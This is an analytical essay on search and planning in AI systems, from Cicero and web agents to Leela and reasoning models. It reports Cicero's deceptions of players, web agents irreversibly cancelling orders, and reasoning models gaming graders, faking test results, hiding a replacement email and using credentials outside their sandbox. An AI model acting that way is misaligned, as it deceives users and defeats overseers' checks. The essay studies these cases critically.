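Suppose an ally has promised to support Cicero and can either do so or attack. The conversation has been friendly, so the anchor policy gives support a probability of 0.9 and attack 0.1. The value function scores support at 0.5 and attack at 0.6 for the ally. If λ is 0.1, the formula predicts support with a probability of 77%. If λ is 0.01, human habits hardly matter and the formula predicts an attack with near certainty.

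Cicero chose its own move by maximizing the value plus λ times the logarithm of the anchor probability, with λ set to 0.003. If Cicero were in the ally's place, the anchor policy would add less than 0.007 in favor of keeping the promise, while attacking has a value 0.1 higher, so Cicero would attack. The human-like anchor policy strongly affected Cicero's forecasts of other people, but it had little effect on its own final choice unless the moves' values were nearly equal. It also influenced that choice indirectly, because piKL had kept play close to human habits in the games from which the value function learned.

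Cicero's planning was shallow by the standards of a chess engine. piKL treats each turn as a separate small game and uses the value function to estimate everything after it.

### Messages that fit the plan

A separate language model wrote the messages. Meta took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. A model trained this way imitates human players, including the ones who lie, so Bakhtin and colleagues had it write messages to fit an *intent*, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient.

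To teach it this, they labeled every message in the training data with the moves it implied. The labels came from another model, trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed truthful. The language model then learned to write a message that fits a given set of moves. If the plan was for England to move an army from Edinburgh to Belgium with French help, it could write to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?"

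During play, the planner supplied the intents. For Cicero, it used the move Cicero meant to make that turn. For the recipient, it chose the move that was best for Cicero among those the person was reasonably likely to make. The planner revised the plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the latest version at the end of the turn.

Several filters then screened each message. One caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. Another caught 65% of messages that didn't match the intent. A third estimated how a message would change the other players' moves and blocked it if Cicero would do worse as a result. It could block a message that told a neighbor about a coming attack.

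Cicero entered an online league anonymously from August to October 2022 and played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The website had a general notice saying that the site took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players that an AI was in their games until the research was over. After one game, a player mentioned in chat that they suspected an AI was playing.

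### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Cicero researcher Mike Lewis, who wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its plans. An article in The Conversation went further, calling Cicero almost entirely honest and describing this as a weakness that informed opponents could exploit.

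Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the invasion with Germany before making England the promise.

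In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. In an example unrelated to strategy, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When a player asked where it had been, it replied, "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]."

Cicero appeared more honest than the people it played in later measurements. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and humans who knew that a bot was taking part. Before each negotiation, the players recorded their planned moves, and they marked every message, sent or received, that they considered a lie. The researchers also built a program that compared the moves promised in messages with the moves each player then made. The table covers messages to human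 players.

| Sender | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient took for a lie | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Humans | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as humans did and came under suspicion about twice as often. It still won 20 of the 24 games. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told the Information Sciences Institute that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and is good because it knows which moves to make. A separate test, with seven copies of Cicero in each game, also suggests that messaging contributed little to its results. The most useful form of messaging gained about 0.2 more supply centers than random messages, which is within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more.

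These numbers don't refute Park and colleagues. About half of the broken commitments the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. It also checks only specific moves, so it can't detect a false promise of alliance and might well have missed the promise to defend England. A low average rate of broken commitments is also compatible with a few serious betrayals, and many good human players treat their allies this way.

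Cicero wrote messages to fit its real plans, but its design suggests how it could still make a false promise. The planner chose only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitates humans supplied the intended moves for later turns, and humans in this game often promise things they won't do. The filter for mismatched messages missed about a third of them, and the filter that protected Cicero's score removed some of the messages that would have warned a victim. So Cicero could send England a false promise without its planner ever comparing lying with telling the truth. Bakhtin and colleagues also say Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

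Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Cicero's treatment of England fits that definition. Their word "premeditated" is harder to support if it means the planner searched for a lie and selected it. Lewis's description is also too generous, because the score filter withheld Cicero's plans from people precisely when they would have benefited from knowing them.

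### A goal inside the game and messages outside it

Cicero's planner represented units, orders, supply centers and predictions of what the six other players would do, but not phones or girlfriends. The language model had learned from the internet, and it probably produced that excuse because people who disappear from online games give similar ones. The planner's narrow model therefore did not confine Cicero's statements to the game, and the excuse went straight to a person who had no reason to doubt it.

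Cicero learned its value function without any dialogue, because simulating conversations would have made self-play extremely compute-intensive. Its training therefore never rewarded a message for getting a person to do something. If Meta had trained the language model on wins against real people, the training would have reinforced any message that changed their moves. Even with winning the game still the goal, those messages could have included flattery, threats or offers that had nothing to do with Diplomacy. Chess engines don't show what such training would produce, because chess moves give them so little room to influence anyone.

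Neither Meta nor its critics report that Cicero pursued anything beyond winning. The score filter chose messages only for their effect on people's next orders, which were part of the assigned task. Cicero is therefore some evidence that a planner with a closed goal can talk to people without becoming world-directed, though it is also evidence that such a planner can deceive them.

### Searching a website by using it

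Most early web agents chose one action at a time. A program showed a language model the current page and the user's request, the model chose an action such as clicking a button, and the program carried it out. A wrong click early in a task often ruined the rest of it. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first search to improve such agents on realistic web tasks.

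They tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two sets of tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a page of classified ads. A typical request is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. Before each action, the agent searches as follows:

1. It takes the most promising page from a queue and scores it with a value function.
2. If the score is high enough, or it has scored 20 pages, it stops and goes to the best page it has found.
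3. Otherwise, it asks the language model 20 times what to do next and keeps the five most common answers. The pages they lead to join the queue, with the current page's score as their priority.

The search can go up to five actions deep. The value function is another language model prompt, whereas AlphaZero used a network trained on game results. The model looks at screenshots and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the right track (0.5) or has failed (0), and the score is the average of 20 judgments. If 8 judgments are "succeeded," 6 are "on track" and 6 are "failed," the page scores 0.55.

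With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Humans succeed on 89% of VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of WebArena tasks. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5% with no search, 32% with a budget of five pages and 37% with a budget of 20. When Koh and colleagues replaced the value function with the benchmark's answer key, the rate rose to 43.5%, so a more accurate value function would have helped, but the search could not reach many of the solutions.

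As with the game engines, more search gave better results. But Stockfish works out the consequences of a move in memory, so it can try a queen sacrifice millions of times without moving a piece. Koh's agent has no model of the website, so it finds out what a button does by clicking it. This is *executed search*, in which the agent explores a branch by carrying it out.

To return to an earlier page, the agent resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the position on the page. Koh and colleagues could reset their sites because the sites were copies, but an agent can't reset a real shop. They also warn that some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

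### The order that the search cancels

Suppose a user has ordered headphones for $80 and asks an agent to switch to a cheaper listing if there is one. The agent opens the order page, and the language model proposes searching the shop, opening the seller's page or clicking "Cancel order." Cancelling is a sensible proposal, since switching might well involve it.

The search clicks the cancel button, and the shop cancels the order. The value function scores a page only after the agent has reached it, so the model judges whether cancelling was a good idea after the order is gone. Suppose 14 of its 20 judgments are "on track" and 6 are "failed," for a score of 0.35. The search goes on to other branches and finds that the cheapest headphones now cost $95. Keeping the original order would be best, so the agent returns to the order page, but the order is still cancelled.

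In Koh's experiments, the reset would have restored it, but on a real site the user has lost the chance to buy the headphones at the old price. A single click the agent made while considering its options caused this, even though its goal was exactly what the user asked for.

The search budget directly affects a web agent's safety, because a larger budget gives the agent more opportunities to change something by accident, whereas it only makes a chess engine take longer. A small budget is still weak protection, because the harmful click may come first. The value function doesn't help much either, since it scores progress on the task, and a side effect that doesn't interfere with the task doesn't lower the score.

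The agent does this kind of harm because it can't consider an action without taking it. It isn't seeking more computers or trying to affect anything outside its task, so the harm differs from the kind Omohundro described. The safety record of chess engines is no evidence about this danger, because their search never moves a piece on the real board.

### WebOperator: putting off what can't be undone

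*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search that treats irreversible actions separately. It defines an action as *safe* if it changes only temporary things, such as the scroll position, an open menu or the page on display, and *destructive* if it changes something lasting, such as server data or browser cookies. Submitting a form, deleting an item and logging out are destructive.

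WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it applies a quick rule based on the type of action. Clicking a button or pressing Enter counts as possibly destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "search" or "back." Scrolling, switching tabs and clicking links count as safe. After acting, it checks the requests the browser sent to the site. A GET request normally fetches information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something.

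WebOperator tries safe actions first and delays destructive ones until there is a good reason to take them. If the second check shows that an action was destructive, WebOperator discards every earlier page in the tree, because those pages may no longer match the site. It then continues the search with the current page as the new root.

To return to an earlier page, it opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach by address and repeats the remaining steps there, comparing each page with the version it saved. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

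In the headphones example, WebOperator would flag the "Cancel order" button and look at prices first. If the cheapest pair costs $95, it can finish without changing the order. If it finds a pair for $60, it still has to cancel the order and buy the cheaper pair, and both steps are irreversible. Cancelling first could leave the user with nothing if the cheaper pair sells out in the meantime.

The first check would fail if the shop had made "Cancel order" a link instead of a button. WebOperator would treat the click as safe and might try it early. The second check would probably detect the change, but WebOperator could only reset its search tree and couldn't restore the order. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss unusual cases and allow irreversible changes. They also report that only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first check turned out to be destructive. Those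 false alarms mostly waste time, which is less serious than the lost order that could result from missing a destructive action.

With a later version of GPT-4o than Koh and colleagues had used, WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's tasks. It did so with a budget of 20 steps for the whole task, while Koh's agent could examine 20 pages before every action. Most of the improvement didn't come from the search, however. Dihan and colleagues added their changes one after another on a smaller set of 155 tasks:

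| Version of the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 47.7% |
| Several checked and varied proposals, no tree search | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search added | 51.6% |
| Handling of destructive actions and faster backtracking added | 51.6% |
| New rule for choosing actions, including deferral, added | 58.7% |
| Trial backtracking in a second tab added | 60.0% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. The full system solved about eight more tasks than the best version without search, so on a set this small the benefit is modest. The table measures only whether the agent finished its tasks, so an agent that cancelled other people's orders along the way could get the same score.

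### Predicting the page instead of opening it

An agent can avoid trial clicks altogether by predicting what each click would do. This is *simulated search*, and it works like search in chess, where the engine tries moves in a model before playing one. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to make these predictions. The model proposes a few actions, drops the irrelevant ones and describes in words how the page would change after each of the rest. It then scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out only the best action.

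Gu and colleagues compared it with their own run of Koh's method on 233 VisualWebArena tasks, with GPT-4o in every agent. The last two columns are averages for the shopping site.

| Agent | Success rate | Actions per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 seconds |
| Executed tree search | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 seconds |
| Simulated search | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 seconds |

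Simulated search gave most of the benefit without any extra clicks. On 100 tasks from real websites, it raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. Gu and colleagues could not run the executed search there because they could not reset the sites. The predictions mattered, because an agent that scored the proposed actions without predicting their results did only a little better than one with no look-ahead.

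In the headphones example, before the agent clicks anything, the model would predict that the shop will cancel the order and would compare this with looking at other listings first. But the prediction about the shop has to be correct. If the model predicts a confirmation box and the shop cancels immediately, the agent may click expecting that it can still back out.

The predictions also get worse the further ahead they go, as MuZero's did. WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one action ahead. With two or three, the model began to imagine clicking on things that weren't on the page it had imagined, and every plan started to look promising. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes the same drift away from the real environment in training, when an agent reaches situations that the model was not built for. It also describes a more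 cautious use, in which the agent chooses an action in the ordinary way but takes it only if the model predicts a good outcome.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that the agents it tested made poor use of the option to try out actions in a predictive model before taking them.

Simulated search removes accidental clicks, but it makes the safety of game engines harder to reproduce because it gives the planner a model of the world, which the engines never had. To predict what happens after a click on "Cancel order," a model needs information about shops, payments and the people who run them. Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o because it had already learned much of this from the internet. They also trained a smaller model that needed no trial clicks in use, but to train it they first had a program click and type more or less at random on web pages, and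 kept 3.1 million of the interactions.

### Web agents in 2026

Success rates have risen a lot since Koh's experiments. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 73.6% on the original WebArena for Qwen-UI-Agent, a specialized browser agent, which is close to the human rate of 78%. However, the agent's developers corrected some of the benchmark's answers and scoring. On a newer and broader benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents solved 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both general coding agents, tied for first place.

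*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that recent models with fairly simple software around them often match or beat heavily engineered agents. An agent without a tree search makes fewer trial clicks, so it has fewer chances to cancel an order while exploring. It can still cancel one by mistake, and it produces no list of branches that someone could check for the mistake beforehand.

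Where developers still use a search tree, the language model may control it. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model decides after each stretch of work which earlier point to return to and what to try from there, instead of following a fixed rule like AlphaZero's for choosing the next branch. The search ends when the model accepts a solution or reaches its turn limit. The surrounding software only checks the model's commands and manages the saved states. For programming tasks, each saved state includes a copy of the code, so the agent can abandon a bad attempt and restore the files, but it has no such copy of a live shop's orders to restore.

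## Leela and reasoning models: search inside the network

In the game engines, tree search is separate code with a limit set from outside, such as Stockfish's clock or AlphaZero's 800 simulations. The argument from game engines relies on this separation. But a trained network might also do some planning in its own layers, without any search code or a setting that counts the steps. Researchers have looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before answering, search in text instead.

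### Leela without its tree search

Leela normally uses its network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network's policy without the search. The network then runs only once per move, in a single *forward pass* that takes the board through 15 layers of calculation and returns a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

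A network could play this well by recognizing patterns in the current position, without considering any future move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues gathered puzzles with one winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

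The network keeps a separate block of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for where it stores information about a move. Jenner and colleagues did this with *activation patching*:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. They change one detail of the board, such as what stands on h6, so that a different move becomes best. They run the network on this altered board and save its numbers.
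3. They run it on the original board again, but at one square in one layer they substitute the saved numbers.
4. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, that square held information the network needed at that layer.

They picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, so that the test would target whatever Leela does better.

The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the winning move from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only about 37%. In the example, the network's choice of a knight move to g6 depends on information stored at h4, although the rook won't reach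 h4 until two turns later.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. An *attention head* is a part of the network that carries information between squares, and Leela's network has 360 of them. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. It has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just the weight for this pair to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as "rook heads" for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's future square usually hurt the network's choice badly.

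The remaining evidence comes from a *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of the network's numbers. It predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching results show that Leela's network uses this information, which the probe alone could not show.

### Seven moves and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. The network held some information about the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seems close to its limit. The count includes the opponent's turns, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The head that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from later moves, which suggests a general mechanism.

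Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz tested 609 positions in which the network gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favor the other line's first move, as one would expect if it compares the two lines.

A minimax search depends on the opponent's replies, which are the second and fourth moves here. Patching showed no significant direct role for either move when it landed on a different square from the other moves. Probes did detect information about these replies, so the network may use them less directly. Cruz concludes that the tests can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

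### Solutions the network finds and drops

Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not at the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles," and 45.6% of them end in checkmate.

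Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Look-ahead seemed to be working, but the later layers were overriding it. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors," or learned preferences for things like a well-protected king. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

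They found that training had not taught the network to reject these moves, at least not directly. Leela's policy learns to imitate how a tree search distributes its visits, and on the forgotten puzzles that search would have given the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The preference for quiet play probably helped in most training positions and carried over to unusual ones where it was wrong. Adding enough search outside the network recovered the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles, and more search often helped KataGo too.

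It is harder to judge a planner by its moves when a network can work out a line of play that doesn't affect its choice, and a change elsewhere in the network can make that line affect it. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network also doesn't establish that the mechanism controls what the network does.

### Is Leela a mesa-optimizer?

These findings bear on the concept of a mesa-optimizer, which came up in the reply to Rischel about AlphaGo Zero. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for good network weights. *Mesa-optimization* occurs when the network that training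 produces is also an optimizer.

The definition concerns how a system works inside, so good results alone don't satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designers did the optimizing.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how the network's objective could differ from the one used in training by imagining a maze-running program rewarded for reaching doors, all of which are red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which from its training scores. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to seek red things would skillfully navigate to the furniture instead of the doors.

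They also explain why training might produce such a network, using a deliberately simple model. Suppose training can supply a total amount of optimization *P*, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each need a different strategy. Building a network that can do an amount *x* of its own optimization costs *f(x)*, and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then benefits from

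(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

If *P* = 10,000 and *f(x)* = *x*², then with two kinds of situation the best *x* is 1, which raises the total per situation from 5,000 to only 5,000.5. With 100 kinds, the best *x* is 50, and the total rises from 100 to 125. Learning to search therefore helps more as situations become more varied. Chess positions are very varied, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that played chess well without tree search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

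Leela partly supports this, but the evidence isn't enough to call its network a mesa-optimizer. The network represents future moves, uses them and seems to weigh some alternatives. Nobody has shown that it runs a general search, or found an objective inside it that it uses to score the results. The forgotten puzzles resemble the red doors, because in both cases a preference that worked in training fails elsewhere. But a preference for quiet moves need not be the goal of an inner search.

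Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that building tree search into a system might make the network less likely to learn its own. Leela has built-in tree search, but its network still learned to look ahead. One likely reason is that the network is trained to predict the search's result in a single pass, and looking ahead helps with that. Without a comparable network trained another way, we can't tell whether the built-in search increased or reduced the network's lookahead.

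The search budget for an engine like Leela therefore doesn't limit all of its planning. Even when Leela is allowed only one position per move, its network looks several moves ahead. But the amount of computation in a forward pass is also fixed. The network has 15 layers and, unlike Stockfish, can't spend longer on a difficult position. Stopping it early makes it much weaker. Sandmann and colleagues measured about 1,055 Elo after ten layers and 2,268 after all fifteen.

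As with AlphaGo Zero, whatever search happens inside the network concerns only the game, so the other safeguards still hold.

### Searching in text

A reasoning model gets around the limit of a single forward pass by writing out its reasoning. It produces each token in one pass, then reads everything it has written so far before producing the next. This lets it propose a plan, work through the consequences, reject it and try another. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network would learn to optimize more easily if it could save and recall intermediate results, which written reasoning allows.

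Developers can still set a budget, usually a number of tokens or a level of "reasoning effort." The extra thinking changes nothing outside the model until the model acts on it, unlike a web agent's trial clicks. But the search space is very different from Leela's, because a chain of thought can cover anything the model can put into words, including how someone will grade the answer.

Developers typically train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. If the check is flawed, training can reward specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure how often models game specifications after training.

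| Setting | What counted as specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose instructions are missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to meet a quota |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
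| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known score | Giving a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, action | Choosing a misaligned action that comes with a high reward |

The email setting comes closest to Omohundro's chess robot, because a language model can read about its own replacement in a colleague's email, which Stockfish has no way to represent. As a control, the email sometimes recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant instead, and only the additional hiding that occurs when the model itself would be replaced counts.

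Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a model that had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the models had done too poorly on the harder settings to game them before reinforcement learning.

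They then varied the reasoning effort of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For three of them, low and high effort meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three cases. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had their highest gaming rates, or tied for their highest, with no reasoning.

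Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a much steeper effect on a single benchmark. The task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which passes a checker that only tests whether each train gets the right label. To catch this, they rename the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took this shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high.

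They also trained two copies of the same model, one with the flawed checker and one with a checker that renames the trains. Only the first learned the shortcut, because its checker rewarded it. Both could reason in text, so reasoning alone didn't produce the gaming.

### What a smaller budget buys

A smaller budget only weakens a chess engine's moves, but it can make a reasoning model more or less likely to cheat. Suppose a task has an honest solution that takes eight steps, an obvious shortcut that takes two and a clever shortcut that takes 20. With a budget of five steps, the model can finish only the obvious shortcut. Raising the budget to ten could reduce cheating because the model can then solve the task honestly, and raising it to 30 could increase cheating again because the model can then also find the clever shortcut. This might be why the Claude models did worse with no reasoning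 than with a little, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Shortcuts that take only a few steps are common in practice. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log file. The honest method takes about eight commands. The model used two commands to list the files, find one containing the grader's answers, and copy them. In another task, a DeepSeek model made up test results for a program it hadn't trained and justified this in its written reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints."

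Limits on other resources can have a similar effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models games they could cheat at, and made one of them, Wordle, harder by allowing fewer guesses. Across most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

A smaller budget can also make models less useful. When *CLASHarness* (2026) raised ten models from low to high effort on computer tasks, five did significantly better, four didn't change and one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got worse. It kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of steps.

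The limit may also have no effect. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 up to 32,000 thinking tokens per request in some sessions and 4,000 in others. The model typically used about 400 per turn in both, so the limit rarely determined how long it thought. Over a whole first attempt at a program, it used roughly 18,000 tokens in both, which was possible under the lower limit because the limit applied to each request separately.

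Hubinger and colleagues describe a further problem with relying on a tight budget. A system with a bad objective can behave well because it has found only a simple strategy that happens to suit its designers. If it runs long enough to find a more complicated one, the good behavior stops. Tests at a small budget would miss this, and developers have a commercial reason to raise the budget later. A token limit also doesn't change which outcomes the model has learned to prefer, whereas proposals to limit foresight in training aim to do so.

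Removing opportunities to cheat worked better in Thaman's tests. Measures such as blocking access to the grader's files cut the rate of cheating by 87.7% without making the models less successful. Likewise, *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no cheating by any agent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its automatic check flagged most runs on a test of calling software functions. Lean gives AlphaProof the same protection, which depends on someone finding every opportunity to cheat.

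*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a programming task whose solution was available in the project's version history. After the researchers blocked access to the history, the recorded trick no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts the agent read protected test material from another copy on the system.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments on reasoning effort are from 2025. Luo and colleagues audited newer ones on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, and counted the solved tasks in which a model had deliberately exploited the test. The most common method was looking up the solution in the version history.

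| Developer | Model | Solved tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Cheating rates rose steeply and then fell sharply. Luo and colleagues don't credit the drop to better alignment, because they didn't give every model the same access to the version history and the internet. Some of the drop may be due to fewer chances to cheat.

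Other recent results on cheating also vary with the test. In August, *BAITBENCH* (2026) reported that seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, often after recognizing that the shortcut was invalid. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. In October, *TasteVal* (2026) found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra on research tasks, and attributed this partly to careful prompt and task design.

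All these models could read files or write answers that their developers didn't want them to use, so the only way to learn how often they do it is to count. Stockfish doesn't need this test because none of its moves can open a file. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. That is an improvement, but a chess engine stays on the board because of its design, while these rates measure a tendency that can change with the next model, a harder task or a loophole that the testers didn't include.

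## Planners whose model includes the world

People use "optimizer" both for a chess engine and for an agent that breaks into its grader's files. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) argues that the word has two meanings and that some well-known warnings about AI switch between them.

*Optimizer* can mean a program that solves a stated mathematical problem. For example, a linear program solver finds the highest or lowest value of a formula within given limits, and a SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such programs can be called *solvers*. *Optimizer* can also mean something that reliably pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do. Skalse suggests calling this kind of optimizer *goal-directed*.

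A program can solve search problems without pushing its environment toward a goal, and it can also do the reverse. If someone connected a linear program solver to a video game, its answers would be meaningless as joystick moves and wouldn't steer the game toward any particular outcome. A simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked will push the game toward high scores, although it only looks up its moves. AlphaZero does both, since it solves a search problem before each move and pushes the board toward a win over a whole game. But Skalse notes that a learning agent is goal-directed only within the environment it runs in, which for AlphaZero is the board.

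Skalse's main example of the slide is the worry that Gwern took from Bostrom, that software planning its own search might decide to acquire more computers and remove anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse accepts that such software might manage its search very well, but he finds no argument that this would lead it to act on the world. He compares a computer that solves huge linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The second computer isn't a stronger version of the first, and it might even be the worse solver. This fits Stockfish, which became a far stronger solver and nothing else.

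### Does the boundary always leak?

Several people replied to Skalse with ways to fill in the missing step. One argued that the distinction exists only in theory, because running an algorithm requires a physical machine whose states match the algorithm's steps, and that machine affects the matter around it. On this view, every solver is a goal-directed system that someone has confined, and it can escape through side effects or because people gradually expand its task.

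Skalse answered that anyone can describe a solver this way, but the description is often misleading. How much a particular system leaks needs to be examined case by case. A commenter, ofer, added that people need a short way to say that a box contains a solver and does nothing else of interest, though saying so wouldn't imply that the box is safe.

Another reply is that every computer changes its surroundings a little, but a goal-directed system has to systematically bring about a particular state of them. Whether a system does this depends on where its feedback comes from. If its score comes entirely from inside the computer, it is rewarded only for states inside the computer.

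The best example of a leak in the discussion involves feedback from the outside world. A hypothetical program searches for other programs and picks whichever one will return an answer soonest. One candidate makes the computer's circuits emit radio waves that reach a nearby router, hacks a bank account over the internet, and orders faster hardware. It returns the answer soonest, so the search picks it. A reply suggests ranking the candidates with a fixed formula that estimates their speed, as computer scientists do in theoretical work, instead of using the time they actually take.

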